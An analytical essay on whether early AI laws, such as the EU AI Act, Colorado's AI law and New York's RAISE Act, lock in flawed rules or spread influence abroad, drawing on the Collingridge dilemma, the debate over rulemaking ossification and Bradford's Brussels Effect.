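# Early AI legislation: does it lock in flawed rules or secure lasting influence?

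## The question and its terms

Early AI legislation means laws on artificial intelligence that governments pass before the technology has settled, before most other governments have acted, or before the feared harms have appeared. The European Union, China, South Korea and several American states have all passed such laws since 2021. Critics say that an early law locks in a mistaken idea of the danger, and that companies and officials then arrange their work around the mistake. Supporters say that early laws set the pattern that companies follow and later lawmakers copy. Both claims are about what happens after a law passes, so they can be tested by checking whether an early law was wrong, whether anyone corrected it, and whether others copied it.

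The EU's AI Act is the best-known case. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it in April 2021. Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues (2021), in *Accountability in AI*, estimated that AI was moving from general principles to regulation about twice as fast as data protection had. Data protection took fifteen years to get from the first international principles, in 1980, to the EU's directive of 1995. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to take effect in stages until August 2027.

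That timetable did not hold. The Commission published a package of changes on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. Legislators conceded in its preamble that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. They also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent.

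A critic would say this law came too soon, while a supporter would say its makers corrected it within eight months of proposing the change. Choosing between these readings requires some agreement on what "early", "locked in" and "influential" mean.

### The dilemma of control

The dispute is older than AI. David Collingridge, then at Aston University, gave it its standard form, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out his two conditions for avoiding a technology's bad effects: people must know that the technology does harm or will do it, and they must still be able to change it. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what to change. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control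 has become costly and slow", as Collingridge wrote in a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018).

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 anyone could have changed its design, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Chesterman notes in *When to Regulate AI* that when a British Royal Commission studied the risks of cars in 1906, it put the dust they threw up at the top of its list. Dust was a real nuisance, but a motor law drafted around it would have left out nearly everything that later mattered. Lawmakers base a rule on a threat model, which is their picture of who or what could cause which harm, and how. Experts can get this picture wrong too. Genus and Stirling recall that the findings of the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s came to determine a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

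A technology gets harder to control over time because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on it, so changing it means changing them too. People also acquire a stake in it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes constituencies that form around a technology and resist control.

Collingridge wrote about machines and infrastructure, but much of his argument also applies to statutes. A legislature that acts early must decide before it knows much about the technology's effects. Companies then hire compliance staff and regulators write guidance based on the law's wording, which makes the law harder to change. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, says early choices can harden into regulation, norms and market positions. The dilemma therefore doesn't settle the debate, because it gives some people a reason to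 wait until more is known and others a reason to legislate before change becomes difficult.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and corrected at little expense. Croy objects that keeping decisions easy to correct itself costs money. If nobody in 1908 could foresee that cars would pollute the air, nobody could work out what monitoring the pollution would cost or how much to spend on flexibility. He also doubts that ignorance is ever so complete. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908, and most technologies fall between the stage when nobody can foresee their effects and the stage when it is too late to change them. AI was at that middle stage when the EU began drafting its AI Act. Percy and colleagues could already list racial bias in American healthcare algorithms, protests over welfare-fraud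 detection in the Netherlands in 2018 and worry over skewed exam grades in Britain in 2020.

### The laws in question

Six jurisdictions supply most of the evidence on AI:

- The European Union's AI Act dates from 2021 as a proposal and 2024 as a law. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* puts the start of its bans at February 2025. Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which developers can build into many products, followed in August 2025.
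- China's government announced in 2017 that it would have its first AI laws and regulations by 2025. It adopted laws in 2021 and 2022 whose norms, as Chesterman notes, closely track principles that the EU and international bodies also embrace.
- South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, as Seoulz, a local news site, reported. It took effect on 22 January 2026, but the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes a grace period of at least a year in which the ministry will generally not impose fines.
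- Colorado passed a law in 2024 on the use of AI in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and the like. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027.
- California enacted Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) announced on 29 September 2025. It requires safety disclosures from the developers of the most advanced models, and took effect on 1 January 2026.
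- New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives 1 January 2027 as the date it takes effect.

### Three meanings of "early"

A law can be early in the sense that lawmakers wrote it while the technology was still changing fast. The laws in all six jurisdictions are early in this sense. The Commission, for example, drafted its 2021 proposal before ChatGPT reached the public.

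A law can also be early relative to other jurisdictions' laws, which determines who can copy whom. California's law came about three months before New York's. China's laws of 2021 and 2022 came before the AI Act, so the AI Act's claim to be first depends on its breadth.

Finally, a law can be early relative to the harm it addresses. The AI Act was late for the biased algorithms that Percy and colleagues listed, but California and New York wrote their laws largely in response to the risk of catastrophes that had not happened. The EU's ban on sexual deepfake tools is new but not early in this sense, because legislators justified it by the "deployment and widespread use" of such systems since they adopted the Act. One statute can contain both early and late rules, so anyone arguing that it came too soon has to say which rule they mean.

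### What counts as lock-in

Path dependence means that early choices have lasting effects because they make later alternatives harder to adopt. It is common in law and often harmless. Lock-in is a narrower term for when a rule known to be flawed stays in force, or continues to shape practice, because changing it is difficult or blocked. Establishing lock-in requires evidence that the rule is flawed and that the people able to fix it knew this but did not fix it. A rule's survival is not enough, since it may have lasted because it works.

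"Flaw" is the hardest of these terms to define, because opponents of a law will call any part of it a flaw. A fairer test is whether a rule fails the law's own purpose or its makers admit that it is flawed. New York's RAISE Act is a clear example of such an admission. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, she attached a memorandum objecting that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and signed them about three months later.

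Colorado took longer, and its case is less clear. Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 law with "reservations", and attempts to amend it in 2025 failed, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. An observer in late 2025 could reasonably have called that lock-in. On 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing the law, after Elon Musk's company xAI sued and the US Justice Department joined on its side, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. The replacement passed within weeks, and Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as a lighter regime that drops several obligations. Whether the replacement is an improvement depends on one's view of the original, but legislators were able to change the 2024 law.

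Colorado, New York and the EU all changed their rules before the duties at issue began to apply, when few companies had built much around them and change was easiest. These cases therefore give little indication of how hard it would be to change the same rules after ten years of enforcement.

### What counts as influence

A law has influence when it leads companies or other governments to do something they would not otherwise have done. Scholars speak of a Brussels Effect when EU rules spread beyond the EU, either because firms apply them elsewhere or because other governments copy them. Similarity between two laws does not prove influence, since both legislatures may have drawn on a common source. For example, governments widely adopted the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published in 2019, so later laws would share some features even if no legislature had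 copied another.

New York again offers unusually good evidence because its law can be compared before and after amendment. The original RAISE Act identified large developers by a compute threshold, based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The amendments replaced this with annual revenue above $500 million, a test that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls identical to California's. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, the same as California's.

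The evidence is thinner for South Korea. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* places the Korean law "in the footsteps" of the EU's and Colorado's. This shows that the Korean law came later and shares their approach of sorting AI systems by risk, but not what South Korea would have done if the EU had waited.

Lock-in and influence are separate, so a flawed law can be widely copied and a sound one can be ignored. The table sorts rules by whether their makers have acknowledged a flaw, because lock-in requires a flaw.

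| | Others adopted the rule or its approach | Others did not |
|---|---|---|
| Makers acknowledged a flaw | EU AI Act: legislators conceded an excessive burden; South Korea took a similar risk-based approach | New York's original RAISE Act: the governor found it too vague, and the state turned to California's model |
| No acknowledged flaw so far | California's $500 million revenue test: New York adopted it | New York's ownership disclosures: an addition to the California model |

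The South Korean entry is provisional, for the reason just given, but its dates show how a flawed law can spread. South Korea's parliament voted in December 2024, eleven months before the Commission proposed any postponement. A government that copies a law promptly does so before its faults have shown, and later amendments to the original do not fix the copy.

### What older cases can show

Most AI laws are too new to settle the question, so people on every side pick examples from older rules: gene technology regulation, export controls on cryptography, data protection law, and the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. Percy and colleagues collect several examples, including early rules said to have delayed the car industry, pollution rules said to have favoured big firms able to pay for compliance, and radioactive drinks that went on sale before any regulator stepped in. They call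 all such examples contested, and on whether early AI regulation is an asset or a liability, they write that "we may never be truly sure which".

A historical case can show that an outcome is possible and how it came about. One early rule that lawmakers found faulty and repaired disproves the claim that early rules always stick. It can also show who had the power to amend the rule and why they used it. But a case cannot show how likely its outcome was. People remember the famous cases because the rules lasted or many countries copied them, while laws that legislators quietly dropped leave little trace, as may well happen with Colorado's 2024 act, which never took effect. Counting famous cases will therefore tend to overstate both lock-in and influence.

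Each case also differs from AI. Much early gene-splicing took place in laboratories that depended on public grants, whereas private companies train the leading AI models. Export controls on cryptography governed what crossed a border, not what firms did at home. Data protection law covers keeping records about people, a practice older than the computer, and the Budapest Convention deals with crimes, the powers to investigate them and cooperation between states. These differences limit what each comparison can support. If gene-technology rules proved easy to revise because a funding agency could rewrite them, the lesson applies only to the parts of AI law that an agency can also rewrite, such as the details of the AI Act that the Commission may change by delegated act, without new legislation. Changes to other parts need a new vote of the European Parliament and the member states.

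## The case for waiting

People who want lawmakers to wait often acknowledge that AI has risks. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) do so in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, an essay on the legal website Lawfare, but argue that legislators are more likely to go wrong by acting rashly than by waiting too long, and that a mistake in a statute is hard to undo. Dickinson (2026) develops the argument at length in *Law Proofing the Future*, in the Harvard Journal on Legislation. He adopts the policy analyst Adam Thierer's default rule of "permissionless innovation," under which a new technology stays lawful until it demonstrably causes harm.

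All three start from what scholars call the pacing problem, meaning that technology changes faster than legislatures and agencies can respond. Dickinson quotes a description of the bind this creates: lawmakers must choose between "reckless action (regulation without sufficient facts)" and paralysis. Like Collingridge's dilemma, the gap also gives some people a reason to start sooner, so the case for delay needs a further claim, that early mistakes last. Set out in steps, it has five premises:

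1. Lawmakers who act early misjudge the harm.
2. They write their mistaken picture into definitions and thresholds.
3. Companies, lawyers and agencies invest in the rule and then defend it.
4. The rule therefore outlives its reasons.
5. Existing law deals with most harms in the meantime.

The case for waiting depends mostly on the claim that rules stay in force after the reasons for them no longer apply. If legislators could easily correct a mistaken rule, misjudging the harm at the start would matter little.

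### Misjudging the harm

Dickinson argues that early lawmakers get the danger wrong partly because of fear. He traces a cycle, from the printing press through comic books and lifts to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at a new technology, come to fear it and then demand a law. The Catholic Church, for example, first hailed printing as a "divine art" and later feared it would undermine the Church's authority. Politicians gain by responding visibly to such fears, whether or not the danger is large.

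Dickinson's other reason is that legislators lack the knowledge they need, and would even if they were calm. He takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge needed to run a society is scattered among its members. To regulate self-driving cars well, a legislature would have to know the limits of their sensors, how much risk people in each town will accept, and how local roads and weather affect the cars. Much of this knowledge does not exist until somebody has to make a choice. For example, Dickinson says that until he bought a house, neither he nor anyone else knew how much fire insurance he wanted.

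Hayek's point is a reason to avoid detailed regulation at any date, and gives no special reason to avoid early regulation, because waiting will not help if nobody can ever gather the knowledge. Dickinson's own example is moderate drinking, which researchers have studied for at least a century without settling whether it is good or bad for people. Governments have nevertheless taxed and licensed alcohol all that time. Dickinson and Frazier partly answer this objection by arguing that, over time, lawsuits bring out facts about failures that no legislature could have anticipated. That works for harms that occur often enough, and on a small enough scale, to reach a court.

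In *A Moving Target*, Leicht argues that the drafters of the EU's AI Act kept aiming at a kind of AI that developers were leaving behind. They first wrote rules for finished systems with a particular use. When general-purpose models took over, they added rules for those, including thresholds for the computation used in training. Developers then began to get better results by having models compute for longer while answering, which made training thresholds a poor guide. Writing in July 2025, the day after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, Leicht said he could not advise a government on whether to regulate models, systems or laboratories.

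Yet he opposed the moratorium, because a sudden advance might call for urgent action, and its effects on jobs or safety might become visible only when it was too late to respond. He supports transparency duties, whistleblower protection and outside testing, which make sense however the technology develops. On this view, uncertainty is a reason to delay comprehensive rules, but not all rules.

### Fixing the mistake in definitions

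A mistaken idea of the danger does the most damage when lawmakers turn it into a precise test. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a posted speed limit, from standards, such as the duty to drive at a reasonable speed that Montana tried between 1995 and 1998. Drivers know exactly what a rule requires, but somebody has to settle the number in advance. A standard leaves the judgement to a police officer or a court after the event. Dickinson draws on the economist Louis Kaplow, who showed that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply. When the facts keep changing, legislators have to keep rewriting a rule or leave it out of date.

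Compute thresholds are the usual example in AI. Dickinson and Frazier point to two state bills: California's SB 1047, which never became law, and New York's RAISE Act in its original form. Both treated heavy computation as a sign of danger so that the stricter duties would apply only to a few giant models. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models cross the threshold too and become subject to the same duties. Dickinson and Frazier also doubt that computation tracks the harms that worried legislators.

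Defenders of such a law can answer that a threshold is one of its easier parts to change, as New York showed when it switched to a revenue test. Dickinson and Frazier could reply that revenue is only another proxy, and that no company yet depended on the old threshold. The example still shows that an outdated threshold attracts attention, because companies that never expected to be covered have reason to complain.

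Dickinson and Frazier doubt that legislators could avoid the problem by writing in general terms, and cite the US Copyright Act of 1976. It protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", but home video recorders and then streaming led to disputes that its drafters had not foreseen. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because any broad wording leads to disputes over new facts. That includes the judge-made standards that Dickinson prefers, and he praises courts for their ability to settle such disputes.

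### Who comes to defend a rule

Dickinson and Frazier say the compliance arrangements around a statute "develop their own constituencies", much as Collingridge said technologies do. *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (National Law Review, 2025) adds that legislators defend old laws to protect their own reputations. The effect can reach beyond the place that passed the law. California's flammability rule for furniture became a national standard in practice, and people only later understood the health harms of the flame retardants used to meet it.

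The charge of regulatory capture goes further. It holds that industries come to control the rules meant to restrain them. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its classic form in 1971, and Dickinson applies it to AI in two steps:

- **Stakes:** A large company may gain or lose a fortune from one clause, while each voter is barely affected, so the company lobbies and the voters do not.
- **Knowledge:** Regulators need technical advice, and the people best able to give it work for the companies. Those companies recommend standards close to what they already do, which smaller rivals struggle to meet.

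David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has made the charge against Anthropic, an AI developer that supports safety legislation.

Dickinson's main example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, had funded a ballot initiative on privacy. Legislators feared that voters would pass it, which would have left the legislature unable to change it, so they rushed through their own bill, relying partly on language and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders. The state's assessment of the regulations found that small firms were likely to bear a disproportionate share of the costs. Dickinson nevertheless concedes that the act, though softened by industry, expanded users' rights and prompted other jurisdictions to consider similar laws.

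It is also not clear that capture is worse for early laws. Companies lobby over late laws too, and an established industry has more money to spend and a firmer idea of what it wants. Waiting would help if regulators came to know as much as companies do, but Dickinson says that lawmakers must always depend on the leading firms for advice, so his argument again supports fewer laws at any time rather than later ones.

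How much a law protects big companies also depends on whom it covers. Mississippi's 2024 law requiring social media platforms to check users' ages covered small platforms as well as large ones, and Bluesky, a small rival to the main networks, stopped operating in the state. But the revenue test that California and New York use exempts small AI developers from the heaviest duties.

xAI sued to stop Colorado's law before it took effect, so the case is only limited evidence against the idea that companies come to support a rule. Companies have less reason to fight a rule once they have paid to comply and it burdens newcomers. AI laws are still too new to show whether companies will come to support them.

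### Do rules outlive their reasons?

Dickinson's most detailed case of a law outlasting the reasons for it is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed it in 1986 against hackers who broke into government computers, and made it an offence to "exceed authorized access". In 1996 Congress extended it to any computer used in interstate commerce, which came to mean nearly every machine on the internet. Employees who checked private email at work, against company policy, could now be breaking a federal hacking law. Employers used the act in workplace disputes, and federal courts disagreed for decades about what it covered. The Supreme Court settled the point in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*, holding by six votes to three that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for private reasons had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database.

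This was lock-in in the strict sense, since critics had identified the flaw years before anybody fixed it. But the case supports only part of Dickinson's argument. Congress did reopen the act within ten years, but widened it and made the problem worse. The courts, which Dickinson wants to rely on for AI, then took decades to fix the flaw.

Dickinson and Frazier also mention that US agencies must write environmental impact statements before major projects. Each statement can cost between $250,000 and $2 million, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found little information on whether the benefits justify the cost. That is a fair complaint about a long-lived rule, but it does not show that the rule is flawed, so it cannot establish that flawed rules get locked in.

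#### The ossification thesis

Individual cases cannot show how often rules become hard to change. The best-known general claim that this happens is the ossification thesis, which concerns rules that US agencies make under powers from Congress. An agency normally publishes a proposal, invites comments and then issues a final rule. McGarity (1992) argued in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* that this once simple procedure had gathered so many extra requirements that agencies were looking for ways around it.

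McGarity put most of the blame for slow rulemaking on the courts. In the early 1970s, judges began to take a "hard look" at whether an agency had justified its rule, considered alternatives and answered objections. An agency that expects a lawsuit must assemble a huge record and write a justification that will survive in court. The White House added its own reviews, and Congress required more analysis. A rational agency responds by starting fewer rules, taking longer over them, abandoning more of them and issuing informal guidance instead. If McGarity is right, a legislature cannot safely rely on an agency to keep the details of an AI law current.

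Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked each of these predictions. They collected all 2,792 proposals that the US Department of the Interior put out for comment between 1950 and 1990 and matched them with 2,718 final rules. The department manages national parks, public land, wildlife and relations with Native American tribes. Its main agencies existed throughout the period, so the researchers could compare the years before and after ossification supposedly set in.

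| Prediction | Before 1976 | 1976 to 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies make fewer rules | Baseline | Over 50% more proposals and final rules a year |
| They abandon more proposals | Nearly 89% became final | Nearly 88% became final |
| They take longer | About 90% final within one year | About 90% final within two years |
| They turn to informal substitutes | Baseline | No clear increase |

Only the prediction of delay held up. About 80% of the earlier proposals became final within 200 days, against about 40% of the later ones. Yackee and Yackee doubted that this amounted to a freeze, because only 17 of their rules, less than 1%, took as long as the five-year average McGarity had complained of. Officials also explained their rules better. The average National Park Service proposal grew from 1,161 words to 3,206, and the average final rule from 849 to 4,014. In 1959 officials typically stated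 only that they had considered all relevant matters. In 1986 they published nearly 6,000 words on the public's comments with a rule on signs and structures in a Washington park.

Other studies had similar results. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, examined all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and reported that the results "largely disconfirm the ossification thesis". Extra procedures seemed to speed rules up, although the effect might fade or reverse as a proposal aged. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, lists two earlier tests. One found almost no link between White House review and the time the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took on 150 rules. The other examined 71 cases in which courts had sent rules back, and found that agencies could still pursue their goals without significant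 hindrance.

#### The reply, and what survives

In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012), Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, answered that the Interior study had tested the wrong claim. He wrote that most rules are uncontroversial and pass quickly, and that ossification affects the high-stakes rules, about a hundred a year across the government. He admitted that proponents of the ossification theory, himself included, had often described it too broadly.

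Pierce also objected that the study measured from too late a point in the process. Agencies expect challenges, so they do much of the work before they publish a proposal. He cited a study of 90 EPA rules in which this earlier stage averaged four years, compared with one and a half years from proposal to final rule. Adding a similar stage to the Interior rules, he estimated that most of them took six to eight years.

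That estimate is shaky because the 90 rules were standards for toxic air pollution, which are far more technical than much of what the Interior Department regulates. A long preparation period for one set of rules also does not show that preparation used to be shorter. Pierce's narrower point is stronger, and some of the Interior data support it. In the years from 1974, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished slightly less than 60% of its endangered species rules within a year of proposing them, compared with almost all its other rules. Yackee and Yackee suggest that the endangered species rules were more politically charged or needed more complex scientific evidence. They also acknowledge that agencies may never have proposed their most controversial ideas, which would not appear in their data.

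No one in this dispute denies that individual rules stall. Yackee and Yackee mention the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's long and unsuccessful attempt to regulate workplace ergonomics. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* describes a worker safety rule that sat for three years in a White House review office, but argues that such anecdotes give a misleading picture of the government as a whole. In the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, Pierce writes that he relies partly on the opinion of people with expertise in particular agencies. Their experience is evidence, but people tend to remember the rules that got stuck. Pierce concedes that most studies of major rules have covered only one or a few of them, and calls the lack of a larger study a major gap.

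All this concerns agency rules, but most of the laws at issue here are statutes, which only a legislature can amend. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied which significant US laws Congress later amended. Some stayed as they were, while Congress strengthened or weakened others soon after passage. Laws that a diverse coalition put together proved less durable than laws from a strong, unified one. Later political conditions, court decisions and features of the particular law also affected the chance of amendment. The study does not show whether an amendment fixed a mistake or, like the 1996 extension of the hacking law, added one.

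The evidence suggests that rules with high stakes and determined opponents can take many years, and that a statute backed by a unified majority is harder to reopen, but it does not support the claim that all rules freeze. American agencies still issue many rules, and Congress changes some major statutes soon after passing them. The evidence on high-stakes rules comes mostly from case studies.

The narrower claim still matters for AI, because the most disputed AI rules have high stakes and determined opponents. But it does not clearly favour delay, because the procedures that make a contested rule slow to amend also make it slow to write. A government that waits for certainty may face years of further delay once it decides to act.

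### Relying on existing law

Dickinson and Frazier would rely in the meantime on the common law, the rules that judges in countries such as the United States and Britain have developed case by case. If a chatbot spreads a damaging falsehood about somebody, courts already consider under defamation law whether the company culpably published it. If an autonomous machine injures somebody, they already consider whether the design was defective, whether the warnings were adequate and whether an operator was careless. Websites that trick customers with false countdown timers or hidden subscriptions are committing an old kind of fraud. Judges can apply broad ideas such as reasonable care to machines that nobody had imagined when those ideas developed.

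One objection to relying on courts is that they usually act only after somebody has been harmed. Dickinson and Frazier accept that courts are "imperfect, slow, and sometimes inconsistent", but answer that slowness can be a virtue if the alternative is a lasting mistake. For new dangers that affect society as a whole, they allow narrow statutes that expire unless legislators renew them, take effect only once officials can enforce them, and have their results reviewed. They doubt that politicians will pass such laws, because voters reward visible action more than patient revision.

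Leicht writes that liability law works well for AI as an ordinary product but less well for systems that act on their own, because it becomes difficult to say who was responsible. This approach would also work less well in China, South Korea and most EU countries, because they rely mainly on written codes, which contain general rules on liability but usually give judges less freedom to develop new ones.

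Existing law is partly the work of earlier legislators. Dickinson's best example of a law ready for new technology is the ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in the Federal Trade Commission Act, which dates from 1914. He notes that consumer protection statutes also go further than the common law of fraud, because a victim need not prove that the seller meant to deceive. Legislatures made those improvements and worded them broadly enough to cover websites, which did not yet exist.

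## The case for legislating early

People who want AI laws soon usually make two arguments, which they often fail to distinguish. One is that the first government to write a serious rule sets the pattern for companies and other governments. The other is that some harms cannot be undone, so a rule has to come before them. These arguments call for different kinds of early law. A government seeking influence has to legislate before other jurisdictions do, while one trying to prevent irreversible harm has to legislate before the harm happens, even if other countries already have laws.

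In arguing for early legislation, EU leaders have relied heavily on the prospect of influence over other countries. In 2019 Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, and Ursula von der Leyen, soon to be president of the European Commission, called for a "GDPR for AI", according to Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, also changed business practice and legislation abroad. When the AI Act passed in 2024, the EU presented it to other countries as the first complete set of AI rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*.

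In its 2021 proposal, the Commission also predicted that demand for AI would grow in the home market because buyers would trust regulated products more. Siegmann and Anderljung explain why that might happen. An employer who buys a hiring system may never find out whether it discriminates. If buyers cannot judge quality, sellers compete on price and the careful ones may leave the market. A safety mark lets careful sellers show that they are careful. This is a reason to regulate, but it applies whether or not the EU acts first.

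### How one market's rules reach others

The theory behind the EU's hopes comes from Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, who set it out in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and in a shorter version, *Exporting Standards* (2014). She built on an older idea called the California Effect, in which manufacturers had to meet California's strict consumer and environmental rules to sell there, and many found it cheaper to build everything to the same standard. Bradford argues that market forces can spread EU rules in the same way, without treaties or threats, if five conditions hold.

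The EU must have a large market, because a company will put up with a foreign rule only if the customers are worth the trouble. Bradford counted 500 million consumers in the EU, many of them affluent. The EU's share of a company's own sales also matters. An EU directive on scrapped cars, which covers recyclable parts and toxic heavy metals, affected Japanese and Korean carmakers but had little effect on American ones, because they sold almost no cars in the EU.

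The EU must also have regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to penalize violators, if necessary by shutting them out of the market. In 2014, Bradford thought several fast-growing Asian economies had the customers but not yet the institutions. The EU itself lacks this capacity in areas its member states still control, such as corporate tax.

Rules have to be strict to spread abroad, because a company that meets the strictest rule it faces will usually satisfy the laxer ones as well. Bradford traces European strictness partly to the precautionary principle, which lets officials act on reasonable grounds for concern before anybody has measured the risk. American regulators generally have to quantify a risk first. Here the two arguments for early law support each other, because a government that acts before it has proof tends to write stricter rules,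 and strict rules spread further.

The rule must cover people or things that cannot move away, which economists call inelastic targets. A company can reincorporate abroad and a shipowner can change a ship's flag, but neither can move Europe's shoppers elsewhere. Bradford therefore expects product safety rules to hold, whereas an EU tax on financial transactions could push trading to other centres.

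Finally, making two versions must cost too much, or be impossible. Otherwise companies will obey the EU's rule inside the EU and ignore it elsewhere. Bradford describes three ways this can happen:

- **Legal:** In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, which American authorities had cleared. Two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so the deal died everywhere.
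- **Technical:** Google had trouble separating its European data from the rest, so it adjusted its worldwide practices to European privacy standards.
- **Economic:** Dow Chemical announced that all its production would follow the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it sold the product.

By contrast, film distributors divide the world into DVD regions, and a company can follow European labour law in Europe and pay lower wages elsewhere.

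This is the de facto Brussels Effect, in which companies spread the rule. Bradford argues that it can lead to the de jure kind, in which governments copy it. Companies that already meet the EU's standard have a reason to lobby at home for the same rule, so that local rivals must pay to comply too. Siegmann and Anderljung are more doubtful. They write that researchers have shown this sequence for only one EU rule, an environmental management and audit scheme, although it is common for American and Californian rules. They expect governments to copy the EU mostly for other reasons, such as trust in its drafting or a wish to trade with it.

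### What being first adds

Bradford's conditions do not include being first. When two equal powers disagree, she writes, "the more stringent regulator prevails". Her history supports this. American consumer and environmental rules set the world's standards until the 1980s, and then the EU adopted stricter ones and took over despite the American head start.

Siegmann and Anderljung argue that being first still helps. Their report is a forecast of the effects of the Commission's April 2021 draft. They wrote it in August 2022, two years before the Act passed, so they had no evidence of the law's actual effects. They reason from a company's choice between selling one version of a product everywhere and keeping a separate version for customers outside the EU.

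If the company sells its EU-compliant product everywhere, it earns the revenue from sales outside the EU minus the ongoing cost of compliance on those sales. If it sells a separate, less restricted product outside the EU, it earns the revenue from that product minus the cost of following other countries' rules and maintaining a second product. The cost of designing the compliant product does not affect the comparison, because the company must pay it to stay in the EU.

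Suppose a company would earn $100 million outside the EU from the EU-compliant version of its product, with $5 million in running costs. A looser version would earn $104 million there, but its separate production process would cost $10 million. The company would make $95 million outside the EU by selling one version everywhere and $94 million by selling two, so it applies EU rules everywhere. If the separate process cost only $6 million, selling two versions would make $98 million, and the company would apply EU rules only within the EU.

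Legislating first makes companies more likely to sell the product version they made for the EU in other markets, for two reasons. First, other governments can see what the EU requires and have a reason to fit in with it, so they are less likely to pass incompatible rules that would force companies to make separate versions. Second, companies have already paid the fixed costs of meeting EU rules. If another country later adopts a rule that is stricter on some point, a company may make a special version for that country and keep the EU version everywhere else.

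Siegmann and Anderljung say the EU may gain some of this advantage just by publishing a draft. They also expected the effect to be uneven. The Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk, and that the rules would add 6% to 10% to the cost of developing them, although a study it commissioned gave a figure as high as 17%. The table gives the forecast for several kinds of product.

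| Product or rule | Expected spread through companies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, some systems for managing workers | Likely | International sellers, and costly to build in two versions |
| Credit scoring | Less likely | National rules already divide the market |
| Government systems, such as border control | Less likely | Governments prefer local suppliers |
| Notices that users are dealing with AI | Modest chance | Cheap to add for Europeans only, but users elsewhere may come to expect them |
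| Bans on particular uses | Unlikely | A ban removes a product from the EU and leaves it on sale elsewhere |

### Does the head start matter?

A sceptic can answer that the EU's influence comes from its market and its strictness, and would have come just as surely if it had waited. China's experience supports the view that acting first achieves little if the other conditions are missing. By 2022 China had already regulated recommender systems, which choose what people see online, but Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that companies would apply Chinese rules abroad, because many already made separate products for the Chinese market.

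The two accounts can both be right. Bradford explains which government's level of strictness prevails, and on her account a stricter EU law would have spread even if it had come late. Siegmann and Anderljung explain why a later lawmaker might keep the earlier law's categories even while adding to them. They suggest that the Act's most important international effect may come from its conformity assessments, the checks that a provider must complete before selling a high-risk system. These were among the first detailed attempts to define what a responsible developer must do. A country that wanted tougher checks could build on them more easily than invent its own.

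The advantage that early rules gain from compliance costs also depends on companies having paid them. The Digital Omnibus postponed most high-risk duties, so companies that had not prepared could put off the expense. In *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), the Spanish research foundation Funcas counted the Brussels Effect among Europe's main strengths in digital policy and warned that postponing key sections of the Act would weaken the EU.

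### A bad template also spreads

Bradford's five conditions require a rule to be strict and enforceable, but not wise. She says she takes no position on whether strict standards are efficient or desirable. A company that finds it cheaper to make one version of a product than two will apply the EU's pointless requirements worldwide along with its useful ones.

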